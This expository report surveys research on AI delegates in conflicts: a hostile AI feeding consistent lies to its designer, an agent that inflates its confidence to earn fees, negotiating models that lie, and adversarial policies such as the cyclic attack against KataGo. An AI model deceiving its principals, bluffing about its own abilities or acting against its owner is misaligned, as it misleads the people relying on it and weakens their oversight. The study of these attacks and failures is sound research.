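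A further objection is that the machine could fire by accident. Schelling wrote that because a threat that works is never carried out, it cannot be too large to deter unless its size makes it hard to believe. This assumes that the machine never fires by mistake. Suppose a threat that always works is worth 5 to a state and a nuclear war would cost it 1,000. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that a false alarm sets off the machine, the expected cost over ten years is about 10, twice the gain. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and did not pass it on. Giving someone like Petrov a veto would make an automated system safer, but it would also give the enemy a reason to think that nobody would let it fire.

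The opponent can commit as well. Schelling described two bargainers who mail each other binding offers. If each signs before the other's letter arrives, neither can give way. Two states with automated launch systems could end up in the same position. A bank's time lock is a good commitment because everyone can see it and a malfunction loses the bank only a morning's business. Automated retaliation is hard to verify and its errors could kill millions, so the theory supports it much less than the payoff table might suggest.

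### Advice that the opponent can also read

Advice is often most useful when the opponent can't see it, unlike a commitment, which has to be visible to work. But many AI systems give the same answers to anyone who asks. Mattsson and colleagues study what happens when a defender and an attacker in a zero-sum game can both consult the same system.

In their model, both players know the payoff table but have limited computing power. They can solve systems of linear equations, but they may be unable to find their best strategies in a large game unaided. The AI has no such limits, but it can't tell who is asking. The theorem is that three conditions cannot all hold:

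- In every game, the AI tells the defender enough to find a maximin strategy.
- In at least one game, its advice leaves the attacker unable to find his own best strategy.
- Both players receive the same advice and everything they need to interpret it.

The proof shows how an attacker can easily work out his best strategy from the defender's. Suppose the AI advises the guard with two targets to follow the 2/3 rule. The attacker sees that she uses both positions, so his best strategy must make her equally well off in either. This condition gives the one-in-three rate worked out earlier. In a larger game, he lists the options her strategy uses and the attacks that do best against it, then solves one set of linear equations. The theorem applies only to games in which the two lists are equally long and the equations have a single solution. Almost all games meet these conditions, and a tiny random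 change to the payoffs turns any other game into one that does.

The theorem also assumes that the attacker can compute anything the defender can, which fits an opponent with better technology. The defender needs advice only if finding optimal strategies is harder than solving linear equations, which computer scientists believe but have not proved.

In the theorem, the defender keeps her maximin guarantee and loses only the extra she would have gained from the attacker's mistakes. Defenders who never asked for advice may lose more than she does, because they now face an attacker who plays well.

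The AI can satisfy any two of the conditions. It could advise only the defender, for example by encrypting its answer with her key or by serving only screened users. Mattsson and colleagues warn that an attacker may then pose as a defender by inventing a history or behaving well for several rounds. Screening helps only if the attacker loses more by pretending than he gains from the advice.

An AI can help as much by supplying facts as by doing calculations. In another of their games, a treasure is equally likely to be in either of two places, and each player searches one. If only one player picks the right place, that player gets 1 and the other gets nothing. If both are right or both are wrong, each gets 1/2. Without advice, each player averages 1/2. If the AI tells only the defender where the treasure is, she gets 1 when the attacker guesses wrong and 1/2 when he guesses right. Each happens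 half the time, so she averages 3/4. If the AI tells both players, they always share the treasure, and she gets 1/2, the same as her average without advice.

Public information can still favor one side if the AI chooses carefully what to reveal. Mattsson and colleagues construct a game with four equally likely situations. Only the defender's choice affects the result in two of them, and only the attacker's does in the other two. If the AI always announces the situation, the defender's average payoff is 1/2. If it announces the situation only when her choice matters, her average rises to 3/4, because the attacker can't use that information and still has to guess in the other cases. But finding the best information to reveal can be very hard, even in simple security games.

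Outside zero-sum games, a well-intentioned adviser can do harm just by being present, as the earlier example of private advice showed. Public advice can do far more harm. Suppose a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker doesn't know which. The attacker's best choice is a minor attack, which gives the defender a payoff of 2. Now add an AI that knows her strength, can prove it, and always acts in her interest. When she is strong, the AI reveals it, the attacker stays away, and she gets 3. When she is weak, the AI stays silent, but the attacker infers from the silence that she is weak and launches a major attack, which gives her −10. Her average payoff therefore falls from 2 to −3.5.

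Here too, it would help her to commit to going without the advice. If she doesn't, the AI will give its advice whenever she is strong, for the same reason that the leader in the payoff table switches back to a. A defender may therefore need to prove that she has no such adviser, or that it can't advise her, which is as hard as proving that a launch system exists.

### Delegates that may be hostile or self-interested

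So far the machine has done what its owner wanted. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, consider a machine that may be working against its owner. Their example is medical, but an opponent who has taken over a defender's software could use it against the defender in the same way.

Suppose a treatment helps 40 per cent of patients and harms the rest by as much. The designer gives the AI a new fact about each patient, which divides them into groups of 40 and 60 per cent, and asks how it relates to the need for treatment. The smaller group consists of exactly the patients who need it. A friendly AI reports this, the designer treats them, and the average gain is 0.4 per patient. A hostile AI reports that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two-thirds of the larger group do. Two-thirds of 60 per cent is 40 per cent, so the lie is consistent with everything the designer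 already knew, and checking the AI against past data would not have exposed it. She treats the larger group, none of whom benefit, and the average loss is 0.6 per patient.

She can control how many patients the AI can affect. If only 25 per cent need treatment and she gives it a fact that singles out 1 per cent, it can cause unnecessary treatment for at most that 1 per cent. It can't persuade her to treat the other 99 per cent, because she knows that fewer than half of them would benefit.

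How much the doctor should reveal to the AI depends on how likely it is to be hostile. When less than a third or more than two-thirds of patients need treatment, she should let the AI sort them as finely as it can if the probability of hostility is below one half, and tell it nothing if the probability is above one half. In the 40 per cent example, a hostile AI has more ways to lie, so there is a middle course. She should trust the AI fully if the probability is below one third, but between one third and one half she should give it a fact that separates just under a fifth of the patients. These limits assume that a wrong treatment does as much harm as a right one does good. If the condition were rare and a wrong treatment did nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the limit would fall from one half to one in ten. A defender who suspects tampering therefore needs some estimate of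 its probability from a source other than the machine.

A delegate that gains from being used can also mislead without being hostile. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, model an AI agent that earns a fee whenever the user gives it a task. The agent knows its chance of success and reports high or low confidence. The user sees how well it performs only when she delegates. They prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium. If the user believed every report, she would blame bad luck for any failure that followed a confident report, so the agent could bluff without penalty.

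A language model then played the agent and was told the true odds for each task. It reported high confidence on 56 per cent of the tasks it would probably fail. On real mathematics questions, where it had to judge the odds itself, its average confidence was 10 points above its accuracy when it was simply asked, and 19 points above when a fee depended on the answer.

An invented example shows how much harm this can do. A finished task is worth 10 to the user. Doing it herself costs 4 and always works, while the agent charges 1 and may fail. Delegating is worth it when the agent's chance of success is above 70 per cent. Half the tasks are easy for the agent, with a 90 per cent chance, and half are hard, with a 30 per cent chance. If the agent reports its confidence honestly, she delegates only the easy tasks and averages 7, compared with 6 if she does everything herself. Suppose it also claims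 high confidence on 56 per cent of the hard tasks. The average chance of success after a confident report then falls to 68 per cent. A user who believes the reports averages 5.9, slightly less than she would get without the agent. A user who knows exactly how it bluffs avoids that loss by never delegating, but she gets only 6 because she still can't tell which confident reports are honest.

Arghal and colleagues found the same pattern when they applied the model's measured behaviour to their game. That behaviour wiped out 68 per cent of what a trusting user could have gained from an honest agent, and 71 per cent of that loss would remain even if the user were fully informed. If every agent were self-interested, a trusting user would do better without them unless more than 64 per cent were highly capable. These figures come from a single model and a stylised two-round game, so they are a poor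 guide to the size of the loss elsewhere, but the remedy carries over. The user needs a record of success that does not depend on the agent's own reports, and she should pay for results instead of use where she can.

### When an imperfect delegate is still worth using

People often delegate to imperfect agents, such as financial advisers who charge more than their clients would like. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, ask when this makes sense. To be willing to hand over every possible decision, a person would need to be confident that she would agree with the agent's choices if she learned what it believed and wanted. For her to hand over one kind of decision, the agent only has to do better than she would on average, through better information or access to opportunities she lacks.

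One of their examples shows how delegating to someone better informed can slightly backfire. A box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and Alice can open it and take the contents or leave it shut and get nothing. On her own she always opens it and averages 2. Bob learns one of the values that isn't in the box before deciding. If he wanted exactly what she wants, letting him decide would raise her average to 2.33. But Bob is equally likely to value every opened box at 4 more than she does or at 3 less. He therefore opens some boxes that he should leave shut for her sake and leaves shut some that he should open, and her average falls to 1.92. The difference in their aims lowers her average by slightly more than the third of a point that his information could add.

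Delegation can still be worthwhile when the agent has options that its owner lacks. In another example, Alice has three boxes that are worth 0.67 each on average if she chooses sensibly. Bob has the same judgment and aims but can also open two better boxes, which raises the average to 1.9. Alice could pay him a fee of 1 per box and still do better than she would alone. Herrmann and colleagues caution that a capable agent may also face worse situations than its owner would have, such as high-stakes automated negotiations.

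All these averages depend on which problems come up, and an opponent can influence that. Suppose a rival always puts −5 in Alice's box. If she keeps opening it, she loses 5 each time. The misaligned Bob opens it only half the time, so if she delegates to him, she loses 2.5 on average, and he is now the better choice. But if Alice knows that the rival fills the box, she can leave it shut and lose nothing.

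## Tests of machines against machines in Go and poker

Researchers have built opponents specifically to beat strong Go and poker programs. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program that loses to human amateurs but won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

### How KataGo chooses a move

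In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to control more of the board. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it.

KataGo assesses a position with a neural network, a program that learns its task from examples. The network gives each possible move a probability and estimates the chance of winning. KataGo then searches ahead from the moves the network rates highly, applying the network to the positions that could follow and concentrating on the most promising lines. Programmers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions examined before each move.

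KataGo learned by playing against itself. Training brought the network's first choice of move closer to what the search had preferred, and its estimate of the winning chances closer to the actual result. A better network improved the search, which gave the network better examples to learn from. Training took the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one graphics processor. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays about as well as one of Europe's top hundred players without search, and that with 4,096 visits per move it is much stronger than the best humans.

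In theory, an idealised form of self-play ends in an equilibrium that no opponent can exploit. Go has about 10^172 possible positions, so real training stops far short of this equilibrium, and some weaknesses must remain. It was not clear whether anyone could find them with little effort.

### A weak player that beats a strong one

Wang and colleagues looked for an adversarial policy, a way of playing designed to make one particular system blunder rather than to play well in general. They froze a copy of KataGo so that it could not learn from its defeats, and trained an attacker against it. The attacker learned much as KataGo had, but only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Because the attacker began by playing at random, it first faced an early, weak version of KataGo. Once it won often enough, it moved on to stronger versions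 and then to versions that searched more.

The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules that KataGo used, it could lose a large territory because of a few stray enemy stones. The attacker was trained with 0.13 per cent as much computing as KataGo, and it won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the attacker lost its next 1,000 games.

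They trained another attacker against the repaired version, and it found a weakness that has proved much harder to remove. In what they call the cyclic attack, the attacker leads KataGo to form a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups. It then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but plays elsewhere, and the attacker captures it whole, which usually decides the game. The attack also worked on KataGo without the repair:

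| KataGo's visits per move | Games played | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo, but a search of ten million visits per move takes over an hour on a powerful home computer. Training the attacker took about 14 per cent of the computing that had gone into KataGo.

The attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals, yet it is weak enough at Go to lose to amateurs. A single rating of playing strength cannot represent results that run in a circle like this. Anyone who had judged the capability gap from ordinary matches would have expected KataGo to win every game.

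The same attacker, with no further training, won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. A player this weak would normally have no chance against either. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the paper's authors, learned the method by studying records of the attacker's games. Pelrine then won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot run by someone else, playing on a public server without a computer's help. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have since used the method against several more programs.

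Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited this weakness before. Finding it took a large computation, but a skilled player could then use it just by reading the game records. A side with weaker machines might therefore not need to discover such a method if it can learn one that others have found.

### Defences that last until the attacker retrains

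From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 per cent of its practice games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a version of KataGo using only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo, and the attacker's win rate rose to 47 per cent when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move.

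In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) studied this defence, after KataGo had trained on such positions for longer, and two others. For the second, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then the attacker against the latest KataGo, for nine rounds. For the third, they trained a new program with a different network design. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board. The new program used a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

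| Defence | Original attacker's win rate | Newly trained attacker's win rate at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from constructed positions | 0% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Low single figures | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% (at 512 visits) | 78% |

A developer who tested only against the original attacker would have concluded that all three defences worked. The new attackers also needed fairly little computing. One raised its win rate against the program trained on constructed positions from zero to 92 per cent with only 8 per cent of the computing used for the defence. The attacker that came out of the nine rounds had used about a quarter as much computing as the program it attacked.

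The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained a new attacker with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing. It won 81 per cent of its games when KataGo used 512 visits per move but only 4 per cent at 4,096. A defender with time to search could therefore have beaten this attacker almost every time, but not the one trained with more computing.

Most of the new attacks still used a ring but changed its size or the stones inside it. A person can defend against one variant about as easily as another, but training KataGo on some variants did not protect it from the rest. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* summarises a possible explanation from David Wu, KataGo's creator. KataGo may have learned a way of counting the empty points around a group that works when the stones branch like a tree but fails when they close into a loop. Tseng and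 colleagues doubt that convolutional networks cause the weakness, since the vision transformer had it too. They suspect self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never have a reason to explore such positions.

In one new attack, the "gift attack", KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones. It plays as if it could then take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. The attacker won 91 per cent of its games against KataGo at 512 visits, but did less well when KataGo searched more. Because the attack does not use rings, defending against every kind of ring would not have stopped it.

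Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks on KataGo took 18 times as much computing as training it to resist them. The defender has to keep running that search in the hope of finding every weakness first, because an attacker needs only one that the defender has missed.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had more success with a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. In 30 games from each of 24 positions that already contained a ring, the original attacker beat an ordinary convolutional network 70 per cent of the time and the mixed network 24 per cent of the time. But they did not train a new attacker against the mixed network, and the three earlier defences had also looked good until someone trained new attackers against them.

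By August 2026 KataGo had moved to transformers. AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports in *Transformers are here* that the new networks play much better and misread complicated fights less often. Those gains are in normal games, and the earlier results give little reason to assume that they carry over to games against a purpose-built attacker. Tseng and colleagues allowed that a much deeper transformer might solve the problem, so the new networks could be safer. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu lists circular groups among the things that Go programs still struggle with.

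### Poker programs and approximate equilibrium

To make the best poker programs hard to exploit, their developers try from the start to approximate an equilibrium. The near-solution of two-player poker described earlier was for limit poker, in which the rules fix the size of each bet. In no-limit poker, players can bet any number of their remaining chips, and the game has more than 10^160 decision points.

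Developers therefore solved a smaller game. They grouped similar hands and allowed only a few bet sizes, and the program treated each real situation as the nearest one in the smaller game. The resulting programs were closely matched. At the 2016 computer poker championship, less than 0.024 big blinds per hand separated the top three in their matches with one another.

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested how no-limit poker programs would do against an opponent that knew their strategy. Their method, local best response, starts by treating all the program's possible hands as equally likely. After each of the program's actions, it adjusts these probabilities according to how often the program would act that way with each hand. Suppose a program always raises with strong hands and raises a quarter of the time with weak ones. If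 half its hands are strong, a raise means it has a strong hand with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.125), or 80 per cent. The method then picks the action with the best expected result, assuming for simplicity that nobody bets again.

This is a crude way to play because it looks only one action ahead. It still won more than 3.18 big blinds per hand from each of the four competition programs that Lisý and Bowling tested, including the second- and third-placed programs from 2016. The programs would have lost less than a quarter as much by folding every hand immediately, which loses 0.75 big blinds per hand.

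The true exploitability of these programs could be higher, since a cleverer opponent might win more. For the same reason, a good result on the test does not prove that a program is safe. Lisý and Bowling showed this with a program that distinguished every hand but planned for only a few bet sizes. When limited to those sizes, the test lost 0.54 big blinds per hand, although an exact calculation showed that the best opponent under the same limit would win 0.09. When the test could choose from 56 sizes, it won 2.4 big blinds per hand. The program was close to unbeatable in the game its designers had solved, but opponents could use bet sizes which that game left out.

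Match results were also a poor guide to which program was harder to exploit. Slumbot, which came second in 2016, had beaten third-placed Act1 head-to-head, but it lost more than Act1 did in the test.

Brown and Sandholm (2018), in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, describe Libratus, a program that addresses several of these weaknesses. Libratus started with a "blueprint", a solution to a simplified game, and used it mainly in the early betting rounds. Later in a hand, it calculated a more detailed strategy for the current situation. If an opponent then made a bet that was not in its plan, Libratus calculated a response to that exact bet instead of rounding it to the nearest size in the plan.

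Calculating a new strategy in the middle of a hand is risky because the right play depends on what the program would have done in situations that did not arise. Earlier programs calculated as if the opponent were also following the blueprint, and an opponent could exploit this by playing differently. Libratus searched for a strategy that would leave the opponent no better off than the blueprint did, whatever cards she held. Errors in its estimates of what each hand was worth to her could weaken this protection, but Brown and Sandholm proved a limit on how much.

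The effect was also measured in smaller forms of poker, where exploitability could be calculated exactly. In one, the blueprint alone had an exploitability of 0.041 big blinds per hand. Recalculating raised this to 0.397 without the safeguard and lowered it to 0.010 with the safeguard. In another, responding to exact bets instead of rounding them cut exploitability from 1.465 to 0.119.

In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four leading professionals who specialised in this form of poker. They shared $200,000, most of it according to how well each did. Each night, Libratus calculated responses to some of the bets that the professionals had often used in the first round and that were far from any in its blueprint. To stay safe, it hardly tried to exploit the professionals' mistakes. Libratus won by 0.147 big blinds per hand overall and beat each of the four.

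No one could calculate Libratus's exact exploitability in the full game, so the match shows only that four experts with money at stake did not find a winning strategy in 20 days. But it was a harder test than a match against an opponent that never adapts, and the nightly repairs used the professionals' probing to improve Libratus. Tseng and colleagues suggest a similar approach for Go, in which the defender keeps updating while an attacker learns to beat it.

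Aiming at equilibrium is only part of what separates safe poker programs from vulnerable Go programs. The programs that Lisý and Bowling tested had the same aim as Libratus, but opponents could still win several big blinds per hand from them. They were weak because the game they had solved differed from the one they were playing. Brown and Sandholm reduced that difference and, in games small enough to allow it, measured the weakness that remained.

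### What the attackers needed

Wang and colleagues could not read the numbers inside KataGo's network, but they could give it any position and see its output. They could also play as many games as their computing resources allowed against an opponent that never changed. Anyone who can download or buy a copy of a system can do the same. Lisý and Bowling's test requires even more information, because the tester must find out what a program would do with each of the 1,326 pairs of cards it might hold. With 56 bet sizes, testing a single hand can take about 74,000 times as much computing as playing it normally.

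An enemy in war may see a system act only a few dozen times, in conditions the enemy does not control, and the system's owner may update it in the meantime. That is too little experience to train an attacker like the one Wang and colleagues built. The professionals who lost to Libratus were closer to the enemy's position, since they could learn about the program only by playing it.

Secrecy and updates give only partial protection, though. An enemy might capture a copy of the system, or practise on a similar public one and hope that the attack also works on the target. The 6.1 per cent success rate against Leela Zero roughly indicates how often an automated attack might carry over in this way. At that rate, an attacker who could make 20 independent attempts would have about a 72 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. This would suit someone probing a computer network, who loses little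 by failing, but not a pilot who would probably die on the first failed attempt. Updates helped somewhat in Go, because an attacker trained against an early version of KataGo did poorly against later ones, but the weakness to rings remained after years of updates.

### Whether a person watching would have noticed

None of these experiments gave KataGo a human supervisor, but the game records suggest that a supervisor who relied on its estimate of its chance of winning would usually have noticed the problem too late. The estimate was typically above 99 per cent for most of the game, and it often collapsed just one move before KataGo lost the ring. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, the estimate can stay high for many moves after the ring is beyond saving.

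She would have had a much better chance by watching the board. The attack builds over many moves, and Tseng and colleagues note that people can easily explain to novices how to defend against it. But she would have had to overrule KataGo, a far stronger player, while it was reporting almost certain victory. Many of KataGo's good moves also look wrong to a weaker player, so overriding every strange move would lose much of its advantage.

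Suppose KataGo plays 100 opponents, losing to the 5 who use the cyclic attack and beating the other 95. With a supervisor who stops every attack but ruins one in ten of the other games, it would win 90.5 games on average. But if every opponent used the attack, KataGo would lose all 100 games without her and win all 100 with her. How much freedom to give her therefore depends on how many opponents are likely to know the attack, and that number may grow once the attack becomes public.

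She could do better by stepping in only when an opponent starts to surround a large ring of KataGo's stones. If that rule spoiled one in a hundred of the other games, the total in the mixed case would rise to about 99. But she would have to know about the cyclic attack beforehand, and the rule wouldn't help against the gift attack.

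## Negotiation experiments between stronger and weaker AI agents

KataGo was far stronger than the program that beat it. A side with weaker technology also has the simpler worry that its opponent's system may be better. Negotiation experiments can measure that disadvantage.

### Employees who haggled through Claude

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which 69 of the AI company's employees let its Claude language models buy and sell belongings for them in December 2025. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The agents, with $100 each to spend, then posted items, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system without consulting the employees.

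Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. One of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, and employees then exchanged the goods. The employees did not learn which market was real, or how the four differed, until they completed a survey.

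For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Each difference was roughly an eighth of the mean price, which was about $20; the median was $12. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku sold it to the same buyer. Employees represented by Opus also completed about two more deals each. Anthropic cautions that the price differences may be overestimates if Opus was better at finding promising trades, since only completed deals have a price.

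Asking for a tougher agent made no detectable difference. Sellers who wanted aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also set higher asking prices, and the effect was not significant once Anthropic controlled for those prices. Buyers who wanted aggressive bargaining did not pay less.

The employees with the weaker agent did not seem to notice their disadvantage. Employees rated each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the ratings averaged 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Of the 28 employees who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that could easily arise by chance.

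These tests are weak. Even if 61 per cent of all such people preferred the results from Opus, as 17 of these 28 did, a sample of this size would show a significant preference only about one time in six. An average in the middle of the fairness scale could also come from deals that were unfair in opposite directions. But the employees had an unusually good chance to notice a difference, because they saw the results of all four markets before answering. Outside an experiment, someone whose agent sold a bike for $38 would never see the $65 sale. Users may therefore be satisfied with an agent that is losing to better ones, so a company that wants to know whether this is happening needs to test its agent against them.

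### Weak sellers lose more than weak buyers

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier experiment with simulated customers and much larger purchases. Nine language models haggled over vehicles, electronics and real estate. The buyer and seller agents both knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost and only the buyer knew the budget. They had up to 30 rounds to agree.

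One experiment measured the cost of a weaker agent using 39 negotiations that ended in a deal whichever models took part. The baseline was the price when DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest models in the test, played both sides. Weaker buyers paid 1.1 to 2.1 per cent more than the baseline, while weaker sellers received 6.9 to 14.1 per cent less, with an average loss of about 9.5 per cent. A seller loses a larger share of her profit than of her price. If her costs are 80 per cent of the price, a 9.5 per cent cut takes nearly half her profit.

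All nine models are now outdated, but sellers were also more vulnerable in an experiment with newer ones. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), a supplier and a retailer bargained over the size of an order and the payment for it. Only the retailer knew whether demand was high or low. The supplier earned $931 on average when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was the supplier and the smaller GPT-5-mini was the retailer, and $680 when the models swapped roles.

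That comparison changes both agents at once, so the $251 difference is not what one side would lose by using the weaker model. Results from the other two pairings separate the effects:

| Supplier's agent | Retailer's agent | Supplier's share of the gains | Retailer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 62.1% | 37.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | 47.7% | 52.3% |
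| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 41.9% |

When the other side uses GPT-5.2, a retailer who switches from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5-mini loses 2.7 percentage points of the gains, while a supplier making the same switch loses 14.4 points. Neither experiment establishes why sellers lose more, but together they suggest that a company with only one strong agent should use it for selling.

General capability predicts bargaining results less well when the agents come from different companies. Liang and Xu also matched the best models they had from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Each model achieved at least 98 per cent of the possible joint gains when it bargained with a copy of itself. But against the other companies' models, Google's Gemini 3 Pro took 66.7 per cent of the gains as a buyer and 47.9 per cent as a seller, while Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27.3 per cent as a seller. Anyone choosing such software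 would have to measure the capability gap in the kind of negotiation they care about, against the opponents they expect.

Instructions could matter more than the choice of model. Liang and Xu told both agents how quickly a deal would lose value to each side with every round of delay. In matches between the two OpenAI models, the retailer's share ranged from about 26 per cent when the retailer was the impatient side to about 67 per cent when the supplier was. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) likewise found that who had written an agent's instructions mattered a great deal. Anthropic acknowledges that its own result is in some tension with theirs. One possible reason Anthropic's result differs from Liang and Xu's is that Liang and Xu's agents knew each other's patience, which gave the impatient side a reason to concede, whereas an instruction to be aggressive gives the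 other side no such reason.

Weak agents also made blunders. Liang and Xu told every agent to reject contracts that would lose money, but in 19.2 per cent of negotiations between the weakest models, at least one side accepted such a contract. The rate was 0.6 per cent for the middle group and zero for the strongest. In the consumer market, the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, exceeded its budget in nearly 12 per cent of cases. A simple program that checks the arithmetic before signing could stop most such deals, and Liang and Xu recommend one for weaker models. It would not stop contracts that are profitable but poor, which caused most of the 14-point loss for the supplier using GPT-5-mini.

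### Knowing what the other side wants

An opponent with better technology may also have better information, but language models do not always benefit from it. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of one model negotiate the sale of a car, with ten terms to settle, including price, delivery date, colour and warranty. In some trials, one agent received a ranked list of the other's priorities. Each side's score ran from 0, for a deal no better than walking away, to 1, for its ideal deal.

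When the seller had the list, its average score fell from 0.446 to 0.402, while the buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719. The buyer's gain is too large to attribute to chance, but the seller's loss is less certain because it is less than twice its standard error. The safest reading is that giving the seller the list helped the buyer but not the seller. A buyer with the equivalent list gained only 0.016. Cosentino and colleagues ran these trials with Qwen3-235B and repeated them with DeepSeek-R1.

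The seller usually understood the list and correctly identified the buyer's priorities in its written reasoning, but it then offered the buyer those things without getting much in return. Requiring both agents to pair each concession with a demand did not produce better deals, and when both sides had lists, it raised the share of failed talks from 13 to 20 per cent. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) reports a related weakness, in which models conceded more when they had good alternatives and little time pressure than when they were in a weak position.

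Leaks may still harm a defender. In the consumer market, some sellers asked for the buyer's budget early on. Many buyers revealed it, despite instructions not to unless necessary, and some then paid more than the retail price because the seller had aimed its offers at the budget. Cosentino and colleagues also cite earlier work in which language models exploited private information when price was the only issue. A budget is easy to exploit because it gives the seller a target number, whereas a list of priorities helps only if the agent can trade one term for another over several rounds. These models did that badly, but later ones may do better. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) already include the exploitation of a counterpart's known constraints among the risks they study in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*.

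### From bargaining to hostile contests

A negotiating agent can refuse a bad deal. If it reliably rejects anything worse than no deal, the most its owner can lose is what she would have gained by trading. The guard in the earlier examples cannot refuse an attack, because the attacker does not need her consent. Zhu, Sun and colleagues describe their price haggling as a zero-sum game, which it is only once a deal is certain. Until then, both sides stand to lose if the talks fail, so even a much stronger agent has a reason to offer acceptable terms. An attacker may have no such reason, because it may want the defender to lose as much as possible.

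No one attacked the agents in these experiments. The opponents were general-purpose models, not trained to find a particular rival's weaknesses as Wang and colleagues' program was trained against KataGo. Anthropic says that it did not make its market especially competitive or adversarial. The measured losses therefore come from stronger play alone. Anthropic warns that agents in commercial use could also face prompt injection, in which someone plants text that makes an agent act against its owner's wishes. An opponent who did this could do more damage than stronger play did, and a seller could probably gain more than an extra $2.68 from Haiku.

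Agents may also behave worse as their interests diverge. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) compared 13 models in negotiations adapted from business-school courses. OpenAI's o4-mini, at its high reasoning setting, lied in 6.4 per cent of cases when there were several issues to trade and in 46.8 per cent when there was only the price to negotiate. Many other models showed a smaller increase. Models that lied more than their opponents tended to take a slightly larger share of the gains. An experiment in a friendly market could therefore understate how much deception to expect in a hostile one.

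A capability gap can also matter less in a hostile contest than in bargaining. The guard's 2/3 rule limits her average loss against any attacker, and no agent in these experiments had a guarantee like that. Scaling up the price differences therefore would not reliably estimate losses in a conflict. The stakes in the experiments were also low. Few people will object to losing a couple of dollars on a used item, and the simulated buyers and sellers had nothing of their own to lose.

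### Whether people would have done better themselves

Project Deal, the consumer-market test and the supply-chain experiment had no comparison group of people who negotiated for themselves. They measure how much people lose by having the weaker agent, which may differ from how much they lose by delegating. An employee whose Haiku agent lost money to Opus might have lost more if she had negotiated with Opus without an agent.

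In *PieArena*, business students who had just taken a negotiation course negotiated directly with a strong agent, GPT-5. When they negotiated only the price of a property, GPT-5 took 60.3 per cent of the gains on average over 68 negotiations. In a job negotiation with several issues, the students took 53.8 per cent over 40 negotiations, which was not significantly different from an even split. The price result suggests that people who refuse to delegate can get a worse deal when the other side has a good agent. But no student had an agent, so the experiment cannot show whether a weak agent would have done better than the students did.

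*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of that choice. In the experiment, 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, with access to an AI that could advise them, comment on their plans or take their turn for them. Groups without AI had achieved 54 per cent of the possible gains in an earlier experiment. Access to the AI that took turns raised this by about 8 percentage points, but the increase was not statistically significant after correcting for testing three kinds of help. Access to the adviser made almost no difference, partly because people changed or ignored its suggestions.

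This is modest evidence for delegating, and it comes from a cooperative setting. Everyone in a group had access to the same AI, so there was no capability gap. The AI tended to propose trades that helped both parties, and players who did not use it also gained. An opponent would have no reason to share its advantage with the other side.

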